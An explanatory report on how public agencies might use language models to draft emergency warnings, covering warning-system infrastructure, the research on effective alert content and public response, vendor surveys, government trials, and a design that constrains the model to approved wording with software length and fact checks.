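# Using language models to draft official emergency warnings and public risk messages

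## How official warnings are issued and what makes people act on them

An official emergency warning is a message from a public authority that tells people about a danger and how to protect themselves. Some warnings, such as a tornado alert sent minutes before the storm arrives, fit on a phone's lock screen. Others, such as a health department's advice during an outbreak, run to several pages and change from week to week. Officials have long written these messages themselves, from scratch or from templates. Public agencies have now begun to use language models to draft warnings, shorten them, translate them and adapt them to different readers. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text that write new text in response to instructions. Agencies hope to write warnings faster and in plainer words, but a model could put a wrong street or a wrong instruction into a message that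 thousands of people then follow.

How much a model can help or harm depends on how a warning gets from the first sign of danger to the people at risk, and on how those people respond.

### From a leaking dam to a phone

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a warning system as three linked parts: the people who detect the hazard, the officials who manage the warning, and the public who respond. Trouble often starts at the links, because each organisation passes the news to the next and considers its work finished. If a dam above a small town starts to leak, for example, the dam's operator is the first to know, and the town can still get an inadequate warning even if every official does the job well.

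Here the operator telephones the county's emergency manager. Before anyone drafts a warning, the manager must decide whom else to involve, whether the risk justifies a warning, which channels to use, and which protective action to recommend, such as evacuating, sheltering indoors or boiling water (Mileti and Peek, 2000). Someone else may hold the legal power to issue the warning. Mileti and Sorensen noted that in some states only the governor held it, while in others a county sheriff or a mayor did. They advised agencies to settle who holds this power, and to name a substitute, before any emergency.

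Research gives officials little reason to hesitate over a warning for fear of causing panic or raising false alarms, though they often do. Mileti and Sorensen found that people panic only when they face immediate death in a closed space whose exits cannot take everyone. They also found that the public went on tolerating hurricane evacuation warnings even though 70% of them proved to be false alarms. That tolerance would suffer if false alarms came often, cost people a lot and went unexplained, but they still advised officials to warn when in doubt. Officials have not always done so. Before Hurricane Katrina made landfall in 2005, state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts about it through the broadcast system available to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026).

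By 1990, computers were already being used to help decide whether to issue warnings. Mileti and Sorensen reviewed one system that used data to give a yes-or-no answer, which the official in charge could override. They thought such tools were more useful for deciding when and where to warn than whether to warn, except in events so fast that people would have time to act only if the warning were triggered automatically.

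Once officials decide to issue a warning, someone has to write the message, and this is the step where a language model would be used. *Development of a Research-Based Short Message Creation Tool for Wildfire Emergencies* (Doermann, 2019) found that agencies write messages in one of two ways. Some fill in a template prepared earlier, which is quick but may not fit the incident. Others write from scratch during the incident, which suits the facts better but means drafting under stress, when mistakes and delays are likely. Preparation seems to be rare. *The Warning Lexicon* (2023), a paper that offers ready-made statements for short alerts, says that FEMA has taught warning design to more than 1,200 people in webinars since 2020, and that only about 10% of them reported having 90-character messages ready beforehand.

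The emergency manager enters the finished text into one of the alerting programs that FEMA has approved (there were 25 in 2019). Some programs also have fields for the event's urgency, severity and certainty, but Doermann saw no sign that these entries change the wording people receive. The program sends the alert to IPAWS, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which the US government created in 2006 after the difficulties of Hurricane Katrina. FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System* page describes it as a national system for local alerting, which is fair, since no president has ever used it for a nationwide emergency. With IPAWS, an official can reach every channel with one submission instead of following a separate process for each.

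The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is an international standard format for alerts, which lets a radio station, a phone network and a highway sign all work from one message. A CAP message can also include web links and text in several languages. When a county sends an alert about a leaking dam, IPAWS, the US national alert system, checks that FEMA has authorised the sender and that the message follows CAP, but not whether the dam is leaking. In 2018, a false alarm about a ballistic missile reached phones in Hawaii because an authorised agency had sent it in the proper form. The alert originator, the official or agency with authority to send public warnings, therefore remains responsible for the content.

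IPAWS sends the alert out through several channels, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Emergency Alert System carries it to radio and television stations and to cable and satellite providers, which must broadcast a president's message but can choose whether to carry local ones. Most do. NOAA Weather Radio, a federal network of more than 1,000 transmitters, reaches people who own a special receiver. An internet feed supplies websites, social media and road signs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the technical rules for broadcasters and phone companies, and the National Weather Service sends its own warnings of severe weather.

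Phones get the alert as a Wireless Emergency Alert, or WEA. Cell towers broadcast it to every compatible phone in the area the originator chooses, including visitors' phones, and nobody needs to sign up. Because it does not travel as an ordinary text message, it can get through when the network is congested with calls. Phone companies take part voluntarily, and users can switch off local alerts but not presidential ones. Britain now also broadcasts alerts to phones, but its government trials in 2013–14 favoured ordinary text messages. *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings using simulated cell broadcast* suggests that this conclusion gave too much weight to the phone companies' expectations and too little to how easily someone can fake a text.

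A WEA could hold only 90 characters until 2019, when the FCC's new limit of 360 took effect. By 2023, more than 95% of phones sold in the US could receive the longer version, though some older phones still show only the short text. The FCC (2026) has since required cybersecurity improvements to keep criminals and hostile states from hijacking broadcast alerts, and has asked for comment on making broadcast and phone alerts more reliable and more accurately targeted.

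### What a complete warning contains

The county has at most 360 characters for a warning. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that a warning needs five things, and later researchers have barely changed their list.

Readers need to know who is warning them. No single source is credible to everyone, so the county would do well to name the dam's engineers beside its own emergency office. Readers also need the hazard and its impact described in terms they can picture, such as "a wall of water 20 feet high moving at 40 miles per hour", and not only that a dam may break. People who can picture the danger see why the instructions make sense, and most people will not follow instructions that seem to make no sense. They need the location in terms that residents use, such as the streets that bound the flooded area, and they need to know both when the water will arrive and when they should have finished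 moving. Finally, they need to know exactly what to do to protect themselves. "Get to high ground" fails because households differ on what counts as high, so the warning should specify "ground higher than the top of City Hall".

*Key elements of effective warnings*, from the United Nations disaster risk information service PreventionWeb, gives the same five elements, so the list is not unique to American practice. Their order also appears to matter. *The Warning Lexicon* cites experiments in which people understood and believed short messages better when the elements came in the order source, hazard, location, protective action and time. US federal training now teaches that order.

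Mileti and Sorensen wanted a warning's wording, as distinct from its content, to be specific, consistent, certain, clear and accurate. They thought even trivial errors could do harm. Someone who sees Broad Street misspelled as "Board Street" may wonder what else in the warning is wrong.

A phone alert has little room for all this. Mileti and Sorensen had rejected the idea that warnings must be short. They argued that people in danger want a lot of information, and that a brief message sends them to neighbours, relatives and superstition to fill the gaps. Twenty-two years later, WEA launched with a 90-character limit. Doermann reproduces two National Weather Service templates that show what the later expansion added. The short one abbreviates the agency to "NWS", announces a tornado warning for "this area" with the time it ends, and has room for only two instructions, "Take shelter now" and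 "Check media." The long one spells out the agency's name and directs people to a basement or an interior room on the lowest floor of a sturdy building, with separate instructions for anyone outdoors, in a vehicle or in a mobile home. Nearly all the added text is about protective action. The location is still "this area", so a reader at the edge of the broadcast has to guess whether the warning applies to them, and the only information about impact is a mention of flying debris.

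Sutton and Kuligowski (2019), in *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels*, argued that the designers of short-message systems had focused on meeting technical requirements and largely overlooked what people under threat need to know. They used existing research and an expert panel to write guidance for officials, with sample templates for WEA and Twitter. Sutton (2025), in slides that credit this work, advises writers to describe the area using familiar landmarks and known physical boundaries, and to name local sources that people already trust. Doermann found most other guidance on short alerts vague, and knew of almost nothing else that showed officials what a finished message should look like.

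### What people do when the warning arrives

When a warning reaches phones in the town below the dam, few people leave at once. Mileti and Sorensen described the usual response as a series of stages. People hear the warning and understand it in their own way, so one person may imagine a high wall of water and another an ankle-deep runoff. They believe it or doubt it. They personalise it, which means concluding that it concerns them and their family, and then decide what to do. Throughout, they try to confirm what they have heard by checking the television, a neighbour or a second official message.

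People tend to follow this sequence, but some skip parts of it. Mileti and Sorensen gave the example of a teenager who evacuates only to miss school. Many of the studies behind the stages were descriptive or relied on simple correlations, and few addressed why some people never hear a warning.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the same behaviour in more detail. In this model, people learn of a threat from official warnings and from what they notice themselves, such as rising water or neighbours loading cars. They must receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it before it can shape how they perceive the threat, the protective actions open to them, and "stakeholders" such as authorities, scientists and the news media. They judge these stakeholders' expertise and trustworthiness. They then use their perceptions to work through five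 questions, each of which roughly matches part of a complete warning.

| Stage of the decision | What the person asks | What in the warning helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | Source and hazard |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Impact and location |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Protective action |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Protective action, with the reason for it |
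| Protective action implementation | Must I do it now? | Time |

When a message leaves one of these questions open, people usually work out what they still need to know, where they might learn it and whether they need it immediately, then look for it. Researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend confirming a warning and talking it over before they act. A vague message lengthens milling because each gap prompts another search. Lindell and Perry warn that, in the worst case, people keep seeking and processing information until it is too late to complete the protective action.

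Milling, or seeking confirmation of a warning before acting on it, is reasonable. Lindell and Perry blame bad responses to disasters on inadequate information more often than on faulty reasoning, and people who confirm a warning may become more likely to comply with it. But milling takes time that people below a dam may not have. Mileti and Sorensen found that people sought less confirmation when the original warning was specific and when officials repeated it. Doermann cautions that superfluous or conflicting details can prolong milling, so a writer using all 360 characters still has to keep the details relevant and consistent.

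Much of the later evidence comes from experiments in which researchers show volunteers a hypothetical alert and ask whether they understand it, believe it, think it applies to them and could decide what to do. Researchers seldom claim that the answers predict behaviour. *The Warning Lexicon* explains that a hypothetical scenario lacks cues such as smoke or neighbours packing, and that people overestimate how readily they would act when nothing is at stake. High ratings are therefore good evidence that people understand a message, but much weaker evidence that they will act on it.

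Dennis Mileti later advised the officials who would write future alerts to remove delay from three places: issuing the message, receiving it and starting to act. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, an account of a 2021 workshop comparing the two systems, took that advice as its starting point. A language model could shorten the delay in issuing, because drafting takes time, and the delay in acting, because wording affects milling, when people seek confirmation before they act. It cannot get a message to a phone that is switched off. Earlier warnings are not always better. For tornadoes, the National Academies put the best lead time at 15 to a little over 30 minutes, since people with longer notice are less likely to follow the guidance promptly.

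### Slower messages and the six CERC principles

Many official warnings are less hurried than this. According to *The Warning Lexicon*, FEMA's first guidelines reserved WEA for events that were urgent (calling for action immediately or within an hour), severe, and either already under way or at least 50% likely. FEMA later also allowed "public safety" messages about less immediate dangers, such as contaminated water, infectious disease and 911 outages. Agencies also publish web pages, press statements and leaflets, which they revise over days or months.

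People respond differently to risk messages that have no deadline. Lindell and Perry observe that they put off looking for information and monitor the situation passively. An earthquake forecast, for example, may give a 67% chance of a damaging shock in the next 30 years, which gives people no reason to act on any particular day. When people do ask questions, they tend to ask many practical ones. Advisories to boil water often fail to explain whether people also need boiled water for making ice, brushing teeth or washing dishes, and often omit alternatives such as bottled water. A writer has room to answer such questions on a web page, and colleagues have time to check the answers. Keeping one week's advice consistent with the last is harder. Mileti and Sorensen recommended repeating the previous message and then explaining what had changed and why.

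The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication (CERC) framework divides an emergency into phases and rests on six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first can conflict with being right, so CERC advises officials to release established facts promptly, admit what they do not yet know and explain how they are trying to find out. Being credible requires honesty even when the news is bad. Expressing empathy means acknowledging people's suffering in words, and promoting action means giving them something useful to do. Respect matters most when people feel vulnerable. A 360-character alert has room for an action and a source but almost none for empathy. Messages during a long outbreak can hardly omit empathy, because officials must keep asking the same people for patience.

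### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the message is complete. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it to predict huge amounts of existing text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that human or automated raters score well. The resulting model writes fluently and has a great deal of accurate knowledge, but it produces sentences by the same calculation whether or not the facts in them are right. If the county's notes leave out the name of the evacuation centre, the model may supply a high school because one is likely to follow "go to" in a flood warning. Researchers often call this hallucination. It becomes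 rarer when the agency gives the model a full incident report or lets it look things up, though the model still composes the final wording in the same way. A real street, correctly spelt, on the wrong side of the river doesn't alert readers to a mistake as a misspelt name would.

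## Choosing which messages a language model should help write

An agency deciding where to use a language model can ask how soon each kind of message must go out, how much harm a mistake such as an invented street name would do, and whether someone who knows the facts will have time to read the draft first. Officials want help with writing in large part because the messages are urgent, but that urgency also leaves them little time to check the draft.

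### Five kinds of message compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the warning research, not measurements.

| Message | Time available | Cost of a mistake | Chance to check | Sensible job for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template written before an event | Weeks | High, because later alerts repeat it | Very good | Draft many versions for staff to correct |
| Live alert | Minutes | Highest, because people may act at once | One hurried reading | Shorten or adapt an approved template |
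| Follow-up update | Half an hour to a day | High if it contradicts earlier instructions | Fair | Combine the last message with new facts |
| Social media post | Minutes to hours | Depends on what it tells people to do | Fair | Reword text that officials have approved |
| Long advice page | Days or weeks | High, but the agency can correct the page | Good | Draft and simplify sections |

Templates are the easiest case because staff have time to check them before an emergency. Staff in the county below the leaking dam could ask a model for dam-failure alerts of 90 and 360 characters, with blanks for the time and the streets. They could then spend a month showing the drafts to the dam's engineers, the sheriff and some residents, and a wrong instruction would reach the public only if all of them missed it. Few agencies have such messages ready, perhaps because a small office can easily put off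 writing dozens of alerts for events that may never happen. A model can do much of that writing, but people still have to check the drafts strictly, because an error left in a template goes out every time someone uses it.

Whether a model should help write a live alert depends on what the official would do without it. With a good template, the official only has to fill in the location, the time and perhaps one instruction. Having a model retype those facts adds a chance of error for almost no gain. But if a chemical tanker overturns beside a music festival and no template fits, a frightened official would otherwise have to write the alert from scratch, and a model's draft could well be better.

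Follow-up updates may suit a model better than first alerts, though they get less attention. The agency already has an approved message, which the update should repeat before explaining what has changed. A model can draft the update from that message and a short list of new facts, and an official can compare the two versions line by line. The official should look for outdated information, such as the address of a shelter that has since filled up.

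When deciding which social media posts a model may help write, an agency would do better to sort them by what they tell people to do than by platform, because posts on the same platform can carry different risks. "Main Street has reopened" and "Leave now by Main Street" are about the same length and may go out from the same account. An agency that lets staff use a model for "social media" without saying more has also let them use it for evacuation instructions.

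Long advice pages have the most text for a model to draft, and reviewers have the most time to read them. Errors can still get through, because a specialist on the tenth page of fluent text can easily miss one wrong boiling time.

### How much of the delay is writing

Faster drafting brings earlier warnings only if writing is part of what makes them late. The time from the first sign of danger until people start to protect themselves is the sum of five delays:

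total delay = detection + decision + drafting + delivery + milling

Detection ends when the emergency manager learns of the hazard. The decision ends when someone with the authority to warn has chosen a protective action. Drafting ends when the text is final, and delivery ends when phones sound. Milling ends when people stop confirming the warning and act.

The figures below are illustrative. They give the minutes that each stage might take for the leaking dam.

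| Stage | Official writes alone | Model drafts, message equally clear | Model drafts, message vaguer | Official writes alone, authority settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Decision | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Drafting and checking | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Delivery | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Milling | 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| **Total** | **87** | **82** | **92** | **72** |

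In this example, the model halves the drafting time but shortens the total delay by only 6%. Even a perfect, instant draft would save just 10 of the 87 minutes. Deciding beforehand who may issue the warning saves three times as much time as the model does, and it needs no software. If the model's message is vaguer than the official's would have been, people spend ten more minutes milling, and the town is worse off even though the alert went out sooner.

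Saving five minutes can still determine whether people leave in time. Suppose the water reaches the town 100 minutes after the leak begins, and a household needs 15 minutes to get to high ground, so it must set out by minute 85. It leaves at minute 82 with the clear model-drafted message, but at minute 87 with the official's own message. The saving is also a larger share of the total delay when the other steps take less time. In a flash flood with five minutes each for detection and decision, ten for drafting, two for delivery and ten for milling, five minutes is 16% of the total.

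The sum assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends, which isn't always true. A manager who waits half an hour for the sheriff to call back can write the alert in the meantime, so drafting it faster wouldn't get it out sooner. The manager could instead use the model to prepare two drafts, one telling people to evacuate and one telling them to stay indoors, and have the right one ready when the sheriff decides.

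### What held up warnings in past fires

Accounts of real disasters attribute much of the delay to the decision and delivery stages. The Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people and destroyed 16,000 structures in Los Angeles County in January 2025. An independent investigation, commissioned by California's governor and published by the Fire Safety Research Institute, affirmed that city and county agencies had failed to plan, communicate and respond adequately, according to *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). Poor communication made evacuations, rescues and firefighting harder, according to Firehouse's *Chaos, Missteps, Command Snafus at Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026).

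The state auditor then found delayed evacuation alerts, communication failures and gaps in emergency planning, according to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). Stone (2026) noted in *State audit of response to Eaton and Palisades fires echoes earlier reports* that the findings closely matched those of previous reviews. Abel (2026) reported in *Los Angeles County after-action report identifies missteps in Palisades Fire* that officials had never carried out some recommendations made after the earlier Woolsey Fire.

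Writing the alerts faster would not have filled the gaps in the plans, and it would have saved only the time officials spent writing. "Communication failures" is a broad label, though, and some of those failures may have involved wording.

The causes are clearer in California's Camp Fire of 2018. Researchers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology rebuilt a timeline of that morning's alerts and matched it to the fire's movements. According to Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork*, they found that bureaucracy and the chain of command slowed the messages in some cases, and that the fire consumed power lines at other points. The article also reports that Maui County sued four mobile phone companies over the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii. The county claimed that the companies had failed to tell officials about network outages, and that emergency managers would have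 tried other ways of warning people had they known. If the county is right, better wording would not have helped, because the networks its managers relied on could not deliver the messages.

These cases led to investigations and lawsuits because they went so badly. They are weaker evidence about a routine emergency such as a burst water main, when the decision is easy, the phones work and the manager may spend most of the time on the wording.

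AI can also help before drafting begins. Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a system that filters and sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need. Such a tool could reduce the time staff take to detect a hazard and decide whether to issue a warning, even though it writes no public messages.

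### What emergency managers find hard

Emergency managers' accounts also suggest that they spend less time writing than gathering facts. The evidence comes from workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that officials from 14 US states, counties, cities and towns took part in the first round. When asked which functions were most critical, they named public information and warning most often, and one said that an agency that cannot warn its citizens correctly "will always fail".

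When asked which functions were their most persistent challenges, however, the officials most often named situational awareness (knowing what is happening), followed by planning. One county official said of combining data from separate sources, "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026." Warning is not among the 14 challenges that Greenberg and Anderson list.

That absence is only moderate evidence against the idea that writing is the bottleneck. The workshop leaders asked which functions used the most time and other resources. An alert that takes ten minutes to write, twice a year, would rank low on that measure even if managers found writing it the worst part of the job. The sample of fourteen jurisdictions is also small, and officials who agree to attend a workshop on AI may not be typical.

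The evidence that managers struggle to write well is stronger than the evidence that they write slowly. According to Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech*, the warning researcher Sutton says that emergency managers too often have to type into a blank text box with no suggested phrases. Help with writing need not come from a language model. Sutton, for example, is developing software to guide managers through the parts of an alert.

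*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI* (Snair, Miller and Erwin) gives an example of a flawed alert about an ammonia leak after a train derailment. The alert is nearly complete, since it names a source, a hazard, a place and an action. But it places the accident at "MP 28.3 BNSF corridor" and orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". Residents would have to work out that SIP means "shelter in place", or stay indoors, while the ammonia spreads. At about 370 characters, the alert is also too long for a WEA. The example is invented, and one of the paper's authors runs a company that sells AI, but Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, also observes that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave things out.

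In the dam example, a clearer message that cut milling from 25 minutes to 15 would save twice as much time as the faster draft did. An agency might therefore gain more by asking a model to find jargon and missing details in an official's draft than by asking it to write the alert.

### What companies sell and agencies can use

Companies already sell tools for all of these stages. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the American market between October 2025 and March 2026 for *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a report for the non-profit research organisation RAND. They divided emergency management into 45 tasks and looked for products through conference exhibitor lists, company databases, experts' suggestions and web searches, some run by language models. They found 1,892 candidates. Removing duplicates, discontinued products, products without AI and products from companies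 based outside the United States left 1,179 products from 717 companies.

Language models also collected the details of each product, and a model from a different provider checked them. Seven analysts then reviewed a random sample and confirmed at least 90% of the entries for every feature. They checked whether each entry was reasonable given the public evidence, much of which came from the companies themselves. The survey is therefore good evidence of what companies offer, but it does not show how well the products work.

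Jensen and colleagues found 131 products for public information, alerts and protective guidance, about 11% of the total. Far fewer than 131 write warnings, because the category also includes mass-notification systems, translation services, hazard apps and gun detectors linked to alarms inside buildings. They concluded that AI in this group makes messages faster to create, available in more languages and better targeted, but does not determine their content.

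They counted 516 products for situational awareness and only 37 for deciding on and carrying out protective actions, with some products counted under several tasks. Companies have built the most products for the work that managers call their greatest challenge, and far fewer for the decisions that delayed some of the Camp Fire alerts. The smaller number may be appropriate, because slow decisions often come from unclear authority, which a county can fix with a signed agreement, and because Jensen and colleagues think that people should continue to lead emergency management.

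Many of these products could fail during an emergency. Of the products surveyed, 78% need a continuous internet connection, and only 10% work fully offline. A fire that burns through power lines could therefore cut off access to the drafting tool as well as the channels for sending alerts. Of the companies, 68% do not advertise round-the-clock technical help, though some may provide it under contract. These figures cover everything from drones to donation software, so an agency has to ask about the drafting tool it is considering. It also needs approved templates stored on a laptop and on paper.

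Jensen and colleagues concluded, largely from a 2025 national survey, that most emergency management offices are still at the earliest stages of adopting AI. In that survey, local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access to AI as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only 3% of state offices supplied AI tools to local or tribal ones. Use has probably grown since, but this uneven access matters for warnings. Greenberg and Anderson cite figures showing that more than half of local agencies have no more than one full-time employee. An official working alone at night may have the most to gain from a model's draft, but has no colleague to read it before it goes out.

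### Use where agencies forbid it

Official figures may miss much of staff's use of generative AI. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit employees to use it, yet most experts believe that its use is already pervasive in state and local offices. One of these experts is Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. In October, she heard about an inaccurate hurricane graphic that a county emergency manager had made with a chatbot. The experts' view is informed opinion, not a count, but the workshops support it. Some participants told Greenberg and Anderson that they used a model their organisation had approved, while others said that they or their staff used personal accounts. Those who used models unofficially said they entered only public information because they did not fully understand how the companies stored their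 data.

A ban is also hard to define when everyday software keeps changing. One participant said that people "woke up one day" to find AI features in their phones, office programs and email. Officials whose organisations had not approved any model worried that less experienced staff might not notice errors in a model's output.

Banning language models entirely may make their errors harder to catch. An employee who breaks the ban is unlikely to mention it, so the supervisor assumes a colleague wrote the draft and checks for typos instead of invented facts. If an agency allows models for templates and updates but forbids them for live alerts, staff have a rule they can follow openly.

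### Government trials

Apart from the National Weather Service's programme to translate its warnings with AI, several government projects come close to using AI to draft alerts. An official told Greenberg and Anderson that one American city's public safety agencies were building AI into their dispatch software so that it could send notifications automatically once a person approved them. The system was unfinished, so there were no results to report. A state official said that an internal language model had cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. That figure is the official's own, and such a request is a long document that other officials have time to review, so the example supports using models for long texts more than for phone alerts.

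The consultancy Guidehouse ran a test in 2024 that came closer to drafting live alerts. Its *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings* explains that researchers gave a model the Warning Lexicon's guidance on content, along with sample phone alerts of 90 and 360 characters and broadcast messages of up to 1,800, and told it to keep strictly to those limits. The test was not an agency's trial in service, so it can help show whether a model can follow the format, but not whether the public would get warnings sooner.

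Two other projects use chatbots that talk directly to residents. The City of Austin paid University of Texas researchers to develop one that gives emergency guidance in many languages, and Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) reported that the three-phase project was nearly finished. California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, has already released a chatbot to the public. LAist's *Cal Fire rolled out an AI chatbot* describes how reporters from the news organisation CalMatters tested it by asking the same question in different words. It listed specific items when they asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but when they asked about a "go bag" or a "wildfire ready kit", it either sent them to the agency's wildfire website or replied that it was not sure. Two of the terms they tried appear on that website.

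An official could have corrected those answers in a minute, but a chatbot writes each reply after the question arrives and sends it straight to the resident. If Cal Fire had used a model to help write one page on what to pack, its staff could have checked it once and given everyone the same list.

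## Turning incident facts into an alert draft

An official who types a few hurried notes into a chatbot and asks for an alert lets the model determine what has happened, what people should do, and how to word the message. It is safer for the official to supply the facts and choose the protective action, and to use the model mainly to join approved wording. The official enters confirmed facts in fixed fields and marks what is missing. Software looks up the approved wording for that hazard, the model combines it with the facts, and software counts the characters. The official then gets a draft that shows where each statement came from.

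### Recording the facts and the gaps

Incident facts arrive in different forms, such as a call from the railway, a deputy's radio message, or a map on someone's screen. The official has to enter them in a short form with a box for each part of the warning. *The Warning Lexicon* lists eight questions that could serve as the boxes, adapted from Doermann's work on wildfire alerts. They cover the source, the hazard, its impacts, where the hazard is, where people need to act, what they should do, when they should do it, and where they can find updates. An agency could add who confirmed each fact and when.

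Asking for both the location of the hazard and the location of the people at risk is useful because the two can differ. Gas can escape at a railway crossing while the people who need to stay indoors live a mile downwind, and a model given only one location will probably use it for both.

The form fails when someone enters a rumour. If a passing driver reports ammonia, the entry looks the same as one taken from the train's cargo list, and the model will word the alert the same way. People can also easily enter the time the alert goes out in the box for when the gas began to escape.

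In a FEMA presentation on a decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts, Olson reported that only 2.9% of 90-character messages and 21.1% of 360-character messages contained all five recommended parts. The official therefore needs to enter "unknown" or "not needed" for any missing part before drafting starts, instead of leaving a box empty for the model to fill with a guess.

Some missing information should stop the draft. Preppr, a company that sells AI software to emergency managers, has published a prompt for writing alert templates in a document headed *Project Licensing and Attributions*. The prompt bars the model from producing a phone alert that lacks a protective action. Other omissions are harder to rank by importance. *Content Mapping*, by Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, compared complete alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release with versions that each lacked one part, and found that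 the effect of an omission depended on the hazard. So an agency can't rely on one rule for every emergency, such as dropping the time whenever space runs short.

### Approved wording from the Warning Lexicon

Once the form names the hazard, software can look up wording that specialists have already checked. The best-developed source is the Warning Lexicon, which began with 470 alert templates from eight American metropolitan areas. Splitting each template into its parts produced 372 instructions covering 91 hazards. Dropping events that call for no protective action, such as school closures, and merging overlapping hazards and instructions left 48 hazards and 112 protective actions. Of these actions, 68 apply to several hazards and 44 to only one.

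Few of the old templates described what a hazard would do to people, so the researchers wrote 93 impact statements using the websites of FEMA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and similar bodies. Fifteen hazard specialists, each with at least 12 years in their role, reviewed the content. Some worried that agencies would use the statements to send too many alerts, or thought certain hazards were unsuitable for phone alerts. For those hazards, which include blizzards and infectious disease, the researchers checked the statements against existing publications instead. Five communication specialists then reviewed the wording. They removed "stay away from sick people" because it could stigmatise some groups and because nobody can reliably tell who is ill in a public place.

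Each Lexicon entry gives the hazard's name, a statement of its impacts, a list of protective actions and at least one example template. For the town below the leaking dam, the template for a possible failure includes an instruction to be ready to leave, and the template for a failure that has happened includes the instruction "MOVE to higher ground". Mileti and Sorensen found almost the same phrase too vague, so an official still has to add a landmark such as City Hall.

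The evidence for the Lexicon is better than for most alert wording. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared Lexicon messages with complete and incomplete alerts that reflect current practice. Each of the 973 participants, all New Yorkers, saw one message about one of five hazards. Those who saw a Lexicon message understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to protect themselves. But *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) shows no difference in whether people thought the alert concerned them, whether they could decide what to do, or how much more information they wanted. The last two measures are the closest to milling, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that people will act sooner.

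A repeat of the experiment with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the Lexicon. The same team wrote the messages and ran the tests, and Sutton now offers agencies help using them. The two experiments covered at most seven hazards. *The Warning Lexicon* cautions that nobody has tested its example templates on the public and that some may exceed 360 characters.

Looking up the wrong entry could reverse the alert's instruction. The Lexicon has separate entries for CHEMICAL RELEASE and HAZARDOUS MATERIALS RELEASE. They describe the same symptoms and list the same 19 protective actions, but the example template for a chemical release tells people to stay indoors, while the one for hazardous materials tells them to leave. An ammonia leak fits both names. If the official writes "hazmat" in the notes, a search could retrieve the template that tells people to leave, which would expose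 them to the gas.

The researchers listed both actions because either can be right, and they meant a knowledgeable person to choose. The official should therefore choose the protective action first, with advice from the fire department or a chemical specialist, and the software should then fetch the wording for it.

### Instructing the model and checking the length

The model now receives the completed form, the approved statements and a set of instructions. The instructions should tell it to use only the facts supplied, to shorten approved statements by cutting words rather than replacing them, and to put a bracketed blank wherever a fact is unknown. They should also set the order of the message's contents. For messages of up to 280 characters, the Lexicon's researchers recommend source, hazard, location, time and protective action. For 360-character messages, they put the protective action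 before the time. The difference rarely matters, because a phrase such as "STAY indoors NOW" gives both the action and the time.

The model returns a fluent draft in which the most likely errors are small. It may change "failure possible" to "failure", or combine two true facts into a false one, for example by giving the evacuation area as the site of the leak. Firm instructions make these errors rarer but can't rule them out.

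Software should check the draft's length, because models work with tokens and can miscount characters, while a single line of code can count them exactly. If the draft is too long, the program can send it back to the model with the number of characters to remove, and after two or three failures it should leave the shortening to the official. It should never just cut off the end. If the ammonia alert published by Snair and colleagues were cut at 90 characters, it would stop in the middle of the railway company's name, before any mention of ammonia or what to do. The program also has to count after the blanks are filled, because "[location]" takes 10 characters but "north of Highway 54 and west of I-49" takes 36.

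Finally, the program shows the official each statement beside the field or Lexicon entry that supports it. The model can propose these links, but it can link a statement to a field that doesn't support it. Software can catch some of these errors by checking that every number, road and place name in the draft also appears in the form. Only a person can tell whether the draft means the same thing as the form, so the agency's approval steps have to include that check.

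### How much freedom to give the model

An agency can limit the model much more tightly than this, or much less.

| Design | What the model can change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Nothing, because ordinary software inserts the facts | No template fits the event |
| Writing from retrieved approved text | Which statements appear and how they join | The wrong entry, or a lost qualification |
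| Model trained on warnings | Every word, in the style of its training examples | The examples' own faults |
| Free writing from a prompt | Every word | Invented places, facts or instructions |

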